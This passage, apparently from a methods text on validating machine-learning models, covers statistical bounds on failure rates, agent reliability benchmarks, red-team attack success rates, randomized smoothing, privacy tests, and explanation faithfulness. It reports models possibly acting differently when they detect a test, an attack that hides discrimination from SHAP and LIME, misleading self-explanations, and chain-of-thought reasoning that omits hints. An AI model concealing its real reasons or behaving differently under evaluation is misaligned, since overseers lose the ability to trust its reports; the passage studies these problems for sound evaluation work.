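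The lender's response should depend on why accuracy fell. Suppose the model is right about 87% of employees and 67% of self-employed people in both years. If the self-employed share rose from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy would fall from 85% to 81%, even though the model was no less accurate for either group. The lender would then need to improve the model for self-employed people. If accuracy had fallen within both groups, the link between application details and repayment would probably have changed, and the developers would need newer training data.

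The interval covers only the difference between 2023 and 2024. Years and regions are clusters, so a validator who wants to predict accuracy in a new year or region should test a few borrowers from each of many years or regions rather than many borrowers from one or two.

### No failures in 300 random changes

Validators also make small changes to applications that should not affect the model's recommendation, such as rounding an income, writing a date in another format or misspelling an employer's name. If a change does affect the recommendation, it counts as a failure. Suppose a validator picks 300 applications at random, makes one random change to each, and sees no failures. The usual formula again gives a standard error of zero.

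The validator can instead ask how high the failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%. Any higher rate would produce a clean result even less often, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. In general,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

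This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a one-sided bound. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.3%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But if the true rate were 0.1%, the same test would still find no harmful answers 59% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

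These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. If the validator had made ten changes to each of 30 applications, and results for the same application had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 300 trials would then give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this adjustment is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one application to the next. Here it gives a bound of 1.4%.

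The bound also applies only to the mix of changes the validator drew. If none of the 300 trials included a misspelled employer, they provide no evidence about misspellings. If the validator ran 100 trials for each of three kinds of change, the bound for any one kind is 3%.

### Repeated runs and reworded requests

Small changes can matter more for an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. The agent may take different steps if a request is reworded, or if the same request is run again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on two benchmarks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers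 had found errors in them.

They ran each task five times unchanged and also wrote five rewordings of it. They computed twelve metrics from these runs and from others with deliberate tool faults and changed data formats. Four of the metrics measure consistency, three robustness, three how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and two how often and how badly it breaks rules. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the first results, from 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models.

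The score for outcome consistency on one task is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task is equally accurate but would score 0.04 over many runs. The first is easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person.

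An earlier formula gave any task with mixed results a consistency score of zero. With the corrected formula, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores describe the five observed runs, as the researchers intended, but a company choosing an agent cares about future runs. Chance makes five runs look more consistent than the agent is. An agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Multiplying each score's distance from 1 by 5/4 removes this bias and lowers the range to about 0.44 to 0.84.

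The metric for rewordings is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents were more robust to tool faults and changed formats. However, a ratio can make a weak agent look robust. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports a score of 1.00 for rewordings on τ-bench, but the model solved only 20.5% of the tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose.

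Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years of new models, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The overall reliability score leaves out the safety metrics because an average could hide rare but severe failures. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

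Other evidence suggests that a stronger model can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, over three runs each, in agents that diagnose the causes of faults. Switching to the stronger model raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but cut the share solved in only some runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. This comparison covers one pair of models on one kind of task, so it doesn't overturn the broader trend. In *New Paper*, a summary of their early results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to perfect reliability within three years. They doubt this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

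The success rate over repeated runs also depends on whether one success is enough or every run must succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and all of them succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.7 and five runs, these are 99.8% and 17%. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three.

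Some inconsistency is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how closely agents repeated their own steps on identical requests. Agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order, scoring 0.87 (interval 0.84 to 0.90), but less consistent in the details they passed to those tools, scoring 0.69. 90% of runs were correct where the order of tools was most stable, compared with 61% where it was least stable. Variation in the details had no clear relation to success.

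### What a failed attack is worth

Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, and testing random changes is not a substitute for testing attacks. If one in a million changes to an application form turns a refusal into an approval, a test of 300 random changes will almost certainly miss it, but an applicant who can try many versions of the form might find it.

Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right and continues to get right under every change of a permitted size. Nobody can try every change, so an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The lender's model classifies 1,700 of 2,000 borrowers correctly. If an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those, robust accuracy on this sample is at most 1,400/2,000, or 70%. A stronger attack that succeeds on 500 would lower the limit to 60%. A weak attack can therefore make a model look more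 robust than it is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

A failed attack is some evidence that a model is acceptable if the validator knows how good the attack is. Kaur compares the chance of failure against an unsafe model with the chance of failure against an acceptable one. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so one failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the attack succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, the factor would be only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, the validator has to try the attack on a model with a known weakness. The estimate will be too high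 if the model under test behaves differently when it detects a test.

Testers can also easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. If that attempt fails, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such attempts, which rules out very little.

### Randomized smoothing

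A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size to a given input can alter the model's output, which gives a lower limit on robustness. Exact proofs are too slow for large neural networks, but randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

The method replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. To classify an input, it makes many copies, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in each copy, and runs them all through the original classifier. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that the original gives most often. If it would give that answer with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

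*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is its ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that gives the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies. These copies form a cloud around the input, and the cloud moves with the input. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to that movement, with 1% of the cloud already beyond it. This boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the input has to move 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16 before half of the cloud is across the boundary and the majority answer can change.

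Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the validator uses a lower confidence bound from the sampled copies. If all *n* copies get the same answer, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*), the same as the zero-failure bound. For 300 copies, it is 0.99. Three hundred agreeing copies of one input can therefore support a guarantee against every small change to that input, including an attacker's, provided that the copies were made by adding bell-curve noise and the lender uses the smoothed model. The guarantee has a 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, whereas Cohen and colleagues allow only 0.1%.

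The number of agreeing copies needed grows quickly with the certified radius. Doubling the radius in this example would take about 1.8 million agreeing copies instead of 300. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the classifier less accurate. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show this loss of accuracy. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1.0 could turn one black pixel white or alter a thousand pixels very slightly.

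| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct without any change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These percentages come from 500 photographs, so they also need error bars. The interval for the 49% is about 45% to 53%.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose the lender smooths its model, which still classifies 1,700 of 2,000 borrowers correctly. The best attack leaves 1,400 of those predictions correct, and certificates for the same size of change cover 1,000. Robust accuracy on these borrowers is therefore between 50% and 70%. Allowing for sampling error extends the range to about 48% to 72%. Testing more borrowers would reduce only the sampling error, which adds about two points at each end. Narrowing the rest of the range requires a better attack or a better certificate.

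Smoothing suits photographs better than loan applications. Adding noise to a category such as a person's occupation makes no sense. The standard method also treats changes in every direction alike, although applicants can misstate some numbers far more easily than others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that certify regions of other shapes.

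### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers of language models also use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. They often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attempt worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. Two rates are comparable if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

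In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 attempts at each request, and the older one on a single attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. The two success rates therefore cannot show which attack is better.

The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt, and another always complies with a fixed 20% of requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 20% for both models. With 50 attempts, it rises to almost 100% for the first model and stays at 20% for the second. The ranking of attack methods can also change. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found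 that one method beat another when each had 5 attempts per request but lost to it when each had 100.

An attack's success rate over several attempts can mean two things. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes counting a request as a success if any attempt works from counting it only if all of them do. More attempts raise the first rate and lower the second. The first suits a threat where one harmful answer is enough, and the second shows how dependable an attack is.

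One remedy is to report the success rate after different numbers of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts it would take to succeed on, say, 90% of requests, and predicts that number from a small test. The prediction assumes the chances of success follow a beta distribution, under which every request eventually succeeds. It could be badly wrong for a model that never complies with some requests.

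Comparing systems requires good measurements as well as comparable targets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that one study had treated as harmful. Complying would clearly have broken the developer's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A judge that errs differently on different systems can also distort the comparison. In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, but their measured rates are 60% and 46%, even though the judge is 80% accurate on each.

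Published reports often omit the information readers need to check such results. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five answers per prompt, but the document does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 sampled. The interval from 0.3% to 3.1% therefore applies to the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, and the rate per answer is unknown. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with its exact numerator and denominator.

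### Membership tests and differential privacy

Cohen and colleagues note that the first proof for randomized smoothing used mathematics from research on privacy. Privacy tests also produce an upper and a lower limit, in this case on how much a trained model reveals about the people in its training data.

A membership test uses a trained model to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A correct inference reveals that the person had a loan, in the lender's case, or a diagnosis, if the model was trained on patients with one disease. A successful test proves that the model leaks at least that much, but a failed test is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a better test might succeed.

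The upper limit comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how the developers train the model. They add random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result very much. Let *M* be the training method, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record. The method has differential privacy with parameter *ε* if, for every set of possible results *S*,

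P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. Now let *S* be all the trained models for which the membership test answers "yes", and let *D* be the dataset that includes the person. The left side is then the test's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. Rearranging gives

*ε* ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

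Suppose the validator trains the lender's model 2,000 times with one borrower's record and 2,000 times without it, which is feasible for a small model. The test is positive for 120 of the models trained with the record (6%) and 11 of those trained without it (0.55%). The ratio of these rates is 10.9, which would suggest an *ε* of at least ln 10.9, or about 2.4. But both rates are estimates, so the validator should use the lower end of the 95% interval for the true positive rate (5%) and the upper end for the false positive rate (1%). The lower limit on *ε* is then ln 5, or about 1.6.

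The test is correct only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but its positive results are correct far more often than not. A validator who reported only the overall accuracy would miss the privacy leak.

Suppose the developers can prove that their training method has an *ε* of 3. The true value then lies between 1.6 and 3. Someone who was initially 50% sure that the borrower was in the data could become at most 83% sure if *ε* is 1.6, and at most 95% sure if it is 3. If the developers had claimed an *ε* of 1, the test would be strong evidence of a mistake in their proof or their software. If they had trained the model without differential privacy, there would be no upper limit on *ε*, however many membership tests had failed.

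Many training methods guarantee only a slightly weaker version of the definition, with a small number *δ* added to the right side. The validator then subtracts *δ* from the true-positive rate before taking the ratio. With a typical *δ* of one in 100,000, the lower limit in this example hardly changes.

The guarantee covers every possible record, including that of a borrower with a very unusual income and job. Such a borrower may affect the model noticeably, while an ordinary one may barely change it, so testing the unusual borrower usually gives a higher and more informative lower limit. Large language models take too much computation to train thousands of times. Auditors can instead create many special records, include each in a single training run with a 50% chance, and test how well they can tell which ones were included. The guesses all depend on the same trained model, so the auditors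 need a bound that accounts for that dependence.

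## Explainability

Validators can check a prediction about a loan against whether the borrower repaid, but they have no such outcome for checking an explanation. If a lender's software gives a short credit history as the reason for refusing a loan, nobody has a record of the correct reason. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, lists this among the main limits of explanation techniques, along with inaccuracy, instability, failure to generalise and the risk that a wrong explanation looks plausible.

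The validator can test whether an explanation has the properties a correct one should have. Removing the features the explanation ranks highest should change the prediction. Similar applicants should get similar explanations. Different explanation methods should broadly agree, and people who have read the explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do. The validator needs several of these tests because any one of them can pass a poor explanation or fail a good one.

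Some models, such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation because anyone can follow the steps from an applicant's details to the recommendation. For a complex model, the lender has to add an explanation afterwards, and it may not faithfully reflect what determined the model's output. Guidelines for banks tend to rate hard-to-explain models as riskier and to set stricter requirements for riskier models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. They suggest letting banks use a complex model that falls slightly short on explainability if it clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank has safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shut-offs.

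The easiest explanation to check is a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, an applicant refused on an income of £30,000 might have been approved on £45,000. The validator can enter £45,000 and see whether the model approves the application. But the same applicant might also have been approved with 15% less debt, so a true counterfactual does not show which factor mattered most.

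### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Many methods do this with Shapley values, a concept from game theory that the SHAP technique made popular in machine learning.

A model might predict the chance of default from only two features, debt and length of credit history. For a reference applicant with ordinary values, it predicts 20%. Replacing the reference debt with a refused applicant's debt raises the prediction to 30%. Replacing only the credit history raises it to 40%, and replacing both raises it to 70%. The effect of credit history is therefore 20 percentage points if we change it first and 40 points if we change it after debt. Its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The Shapley value of debt is the average of 10 and 30, or 20 points. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between the predictions for the refused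 applicant and the reference applicant.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the general formula. For feature *j* out of *d* features,

*φ*ⱼ = (1/*d*) Σ_S [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ] / C(*d* − 1, |*S*|).

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values, and C(*d* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets the same size as *S*. With 30 features, the sum for each feature covers more than 500 million sets. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually samples sets at random and averages the differences, so the result has a standard error. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.4 and the software samples 100 sets, the standard error is 0.04.

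### Two reasons too close to rank

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant, and the attributions are 0.30 for a short credit history, 0.27 for high debt and 0.12 for the next feature. Each has an independent standard error of 0.04. The gap between the top two is 0.03, with a standard error of

√(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057.

The 95% interval for the difference between the top two values is −0.08 to 0.14, so their order is unresolved. If the true values were exactly 0.30 and 0.27, about three in ten runs would wrongly rank debt first.

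Goldwasser and Hooker test such rankings with a method that accounts for the analyst picking the top feature after seeing the scores. Here, it gives a p-value of about 0.60 for the claim that credit history is the largest reason, but about 0.008 for the claim that credit history and debt are the top two, in either order. The lender therefore knows the two main reasons but not which comes first.

InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned lenders that they must give "specific and accurate reasons" for refusals even when they use complex models. A letter that names both reasons without ranking them would be consistent with the lender's evidence, but one that names only the top reason would not, because another run of the software might have named a different reason for the same applicant. Similarly, if a letter gives four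 reasons and the fourth and fifth scores are close, chance may decide which of the two it includes.

The lender can reduce this error by sampling more sets. With 1,400 sets instead of 100, a gap of 0.03 would be just significant, if the gap stayed that size. The validator should not keep adding samples until the ordinary test is significant, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker provide a sequential test that accounts for repeated testing.

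Even a precise attribution does not show a loan applicant what to change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading an attribution score as the effect of changing a feature by one unit. Before advising an applicant to reduce their debt, the lender should run the model with the lower debt to confirm that it would approve the loan.

### Choices that sampling cannot settle

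The standard error of 0.04 covers only the random sampling of sets. Attributions also depend on the baseline, the reference values that stand in for missing features. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, while average income is £28,000 for all applicants and £42,000 for approved applicants. If higher income always lowers the predicted risk, this person's income lowers their predicted risk relative to the first baseline and raises it relative to the second. Sarpong and Commey cite work on integrated gradients, another attribution method, in which changing the baseline from zero to the average could reverse the sign of the attribution for most features.

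They argue that this is a fault only if the analyst does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one, since different baselines answer different questions. Approved applicants are a natural baseline for a refusal letter because the refused applicant wants to know how they differed from people who got loans.

When features are correlated, their Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in missing features. Suppose the model uses income but ignores job title. If the software fills in missing features independently of the ones it knows, job title gets a score of zero. If it fills them in with values typical of people with the same job title, job title gets some of the credit because it helps to predict income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods can contradict each other in credit scoring, where features such as age and account balance are often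 correlated.

Retraining can also change an explanation, because two models may make the same predictions using different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that gave the same prediction, 76.8% differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. The attributions for tree models were exact, so the differences were not sampling noise. These figures probably overstate the effect of retraining one model on new data, because switching from a decision-tree model to a linear one is a larger change.

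Whether to count this variation depends on the quantity being estimated. The reasons for refusing the applicant concern only the model used for that decision, so the variation doesn't count. It does count if the lender wants to claim that credit history is generally the main driver of refusals, or that the reasons will be similar under next year's model. The validator could then retrain the model ten times on resampled data and measure the spread in attributions. If a feature's attribution had a standard deviation of 0.06 between models, its total standard error would rise from 0.04 to about 0.07.

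### Removing features to test faithfulness

If credit history drove the refusal, replacing it with the reference value should change the prediction. In the two-feature example, this lowers the predicted chance of default from 70% to 30%. This fall of 40 percentage points is the explanation's comprehensiveness for its top feature. Sufficiency measures the fall when the validator keeps only the top feature and replaces the rest. Here, the prediction falls by 30 points, from 70% to 40%. A faithful explanation should have a large fall for comprehensiveness and a small one for sufficiency. A deletion curve plots the prediction as the validator removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked.

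Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If the validator replaces a random set of features *R*, it is

infidelity = E[ ( Σ_{i∈R} *φ*ᵢ − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*) ) )² ],

the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the actual change. Removing credit history should lower the prediction by 30 points but lowers it by 40. Removing debt should lower it by 20 but lowers it by 30. Removing both lowers it by 50, as predicted. If these three cases are equally likely, the typical error is about 8 points. No pair of scores could get all three right, because 40 and 30 do not add up to 50. Some infidelity is therefore unavoidable when features interact, and it does not prove that the software has made a mistake.

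To measure faithfulness across the whole model, the validator needs to test many applicants and compare the results with those from replacing random features. Suppose replacing the top two features reverses the decision for 148 of 200 refused applicants, while replacing two random features reverses it for 30. The reversal rate is then 74% for the top features, with a Wilson interval of about 68% to 80%, and 15% for the random ones.

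The main objection to testing explanations by removing features is that removal creates unrealistic inputs. If the validator sets an applicant's debt to zero but leaves the monthly repayments on the form, the input is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason rather than because debt was important. ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses this by removing the features ranked most important from all the data, training a new model and checking whether accuracy falls more than after random removal. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and ROAR also tests a different model. The new model might infer the missing information from the repayments and stay accurate, even though the original relied on debt.

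A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic inputs to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on SHAP and a similar method, LIME. The developer builds a model that discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs those methods use, so the explanations look fair. A validator should therefore not accept an explanation in place of the fairness tests on real applicants.

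A validator can also test an explanation method by creating a case where the main reason for the model's predictions is known. They add to the training records a meaningless code that matches repayment perfectly, train a copy of the model on those records, and confirm that it relies on the code. They then check whether the explanation ranks the code near the top. A method that passes this test might still miss a subtler shortcut.

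### Stability and agreement

To test stability, the validator changes an applicant's details slightly and recomputes the attributions. Max-sensitivity is the largest resulting change,

max ‖*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*x*)‖ over all inputs *y* within distance *r* of *x*.

As with attacks, a search can miss the worst case, so the largest change found in 100 attempts, for example, is a lower limit on the largest possible change. The validator should also run the software several times on the unchanged application, because with a standard error of 0.04, two such runs typically differ by 0.057 on each feature.

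An explanation's stability does not establish whether it is useful or correct. Software that gave everyone the same reasons would be perfectly stable, yet its explanations may be useless. If a model treats people differently above and below an income threshold, the reasons for two applicants on either side of the threshold should differ, even if the applicants are otherwise alike.

Agreement between methods is easy to compute. Suppose one method ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same features 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's rank correlation is

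*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) ) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8,

where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features. The correlation is high and the methods agree on the top two, but they give different main reasons. For refusal letters, agreement on the top few features matters more than the overall correlation.

Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in 2022 and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and treat interactions, and looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. Sarpong and Commey advise that, before reporting a disagreement between two methods, researchers check that both explain the same output with the same features and baseline, and that the sampling error is small.

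They also object to treating disagreement as error, because two methods that answer different questions should give different answers. Agreement does not prove that the methods are right either, because two methods that fill in missing values in the same unrealistic way can make the same mistake, as judge models do.

### Sanity checks and automated scores

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two basic checks for explanation methods in 2018. One replaces the model's learned internal values with random ones, and the other retrains the model on shuffled outcomes. Both remove what the model had learned, so the explanation should change. Two popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check. The lender's validator can shuffle the repayment outcomes, retrain the model and explain the same applicant again. If credit history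 still scores 0.30, the explanation does not depend on what the model learned about repayment. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to the inner workings of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many components, each meant to represent one concept. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what activates a component, and another scores how well the description predicts the component's activity on new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the scores were often similar for trained language models and those with random parameters.

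In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known components, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the components, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the components a model uses.

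The scores are also unreliable, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, showed by changing one part of the scoring process at a time. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 components per experiment. The parts they changed were the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three autoencoder designs. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between components:

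ICC = between-component variance / (between-component variance + within-component variance).

A value below 0.5 counts as poor. The table gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Scoring metric | New random draw | New text collection | New description writer | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predict activity word by word | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.86, 0.93 |
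| Detection: pick out passages that activate the component | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing: judge whether the right words are marked | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity: check that only the concept causes strong activity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.48, 0.29 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Together, the four choices accounted for more variance than autoencoder design for every metric on both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone contributed 59% of the variance and design less than 7%. Design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection contributed 50%. Some variation between text collections is legitimate, because a component that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two similar collections of general web text.

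The result is most damaging for people who pick out individual components. On most metrics, the ten highest-scoring components in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were steadier, ranging from 0.66 to 0.69 for detection on Pythia across the four text collections. The small share for design may also mean that the three designs were about equally interpretable. The study used a single scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5.

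### Predicting the model from its explanations

A useful explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, both without and with GPT-4's explanation. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

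The explanations led to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If they changed more than about 50 predictions in total, for better or worse, that net gain would not be statistically significant. The effect also depended on the related questions, from a loss of 2 points on one set to a gain of 6 on another. A validator running such a test should measure confidence as well as accuracy, because an explanation could do harm if it makes loan officers more confident but not more accurate.

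Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with language models as the predictors. They asked 18 models to make decisions on topics such as heart disease and income, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each decision on a similar case from the same dataset, which avoids unrealistic inputs. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

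normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to information about how they produce their answers.

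But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An average gain can therefore hide explanations that would seriously mislead readers.

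### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reflects what determined the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in only 39% of such cases.

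The rate at which models acknowledge using a hint depends heavily on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to classify the reasoning in 10,276 cases where one of 12 models switched to the hinted answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of judge models for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge of whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The sampling standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so an ordinary confidence interval would miss nearly all the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of method.

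The methods disagreed most on hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method counted the reasoning as faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. Most of these models mentioned the opinion, but Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge, did not accept that they had presented it as a reason. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

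*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer. In some models, more than half of the reasoning classed as unfaithful was faithful by other measures. Allowing more computation for the answers raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper does not conclude that all written reasoning is faithful.

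*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked several other faithfulness measures against an outside criterion, and one of them ranked a less faithful model above a more faithful one. A validator who reports a faithfulness rate should therefore use more than one measure and state what each one counts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

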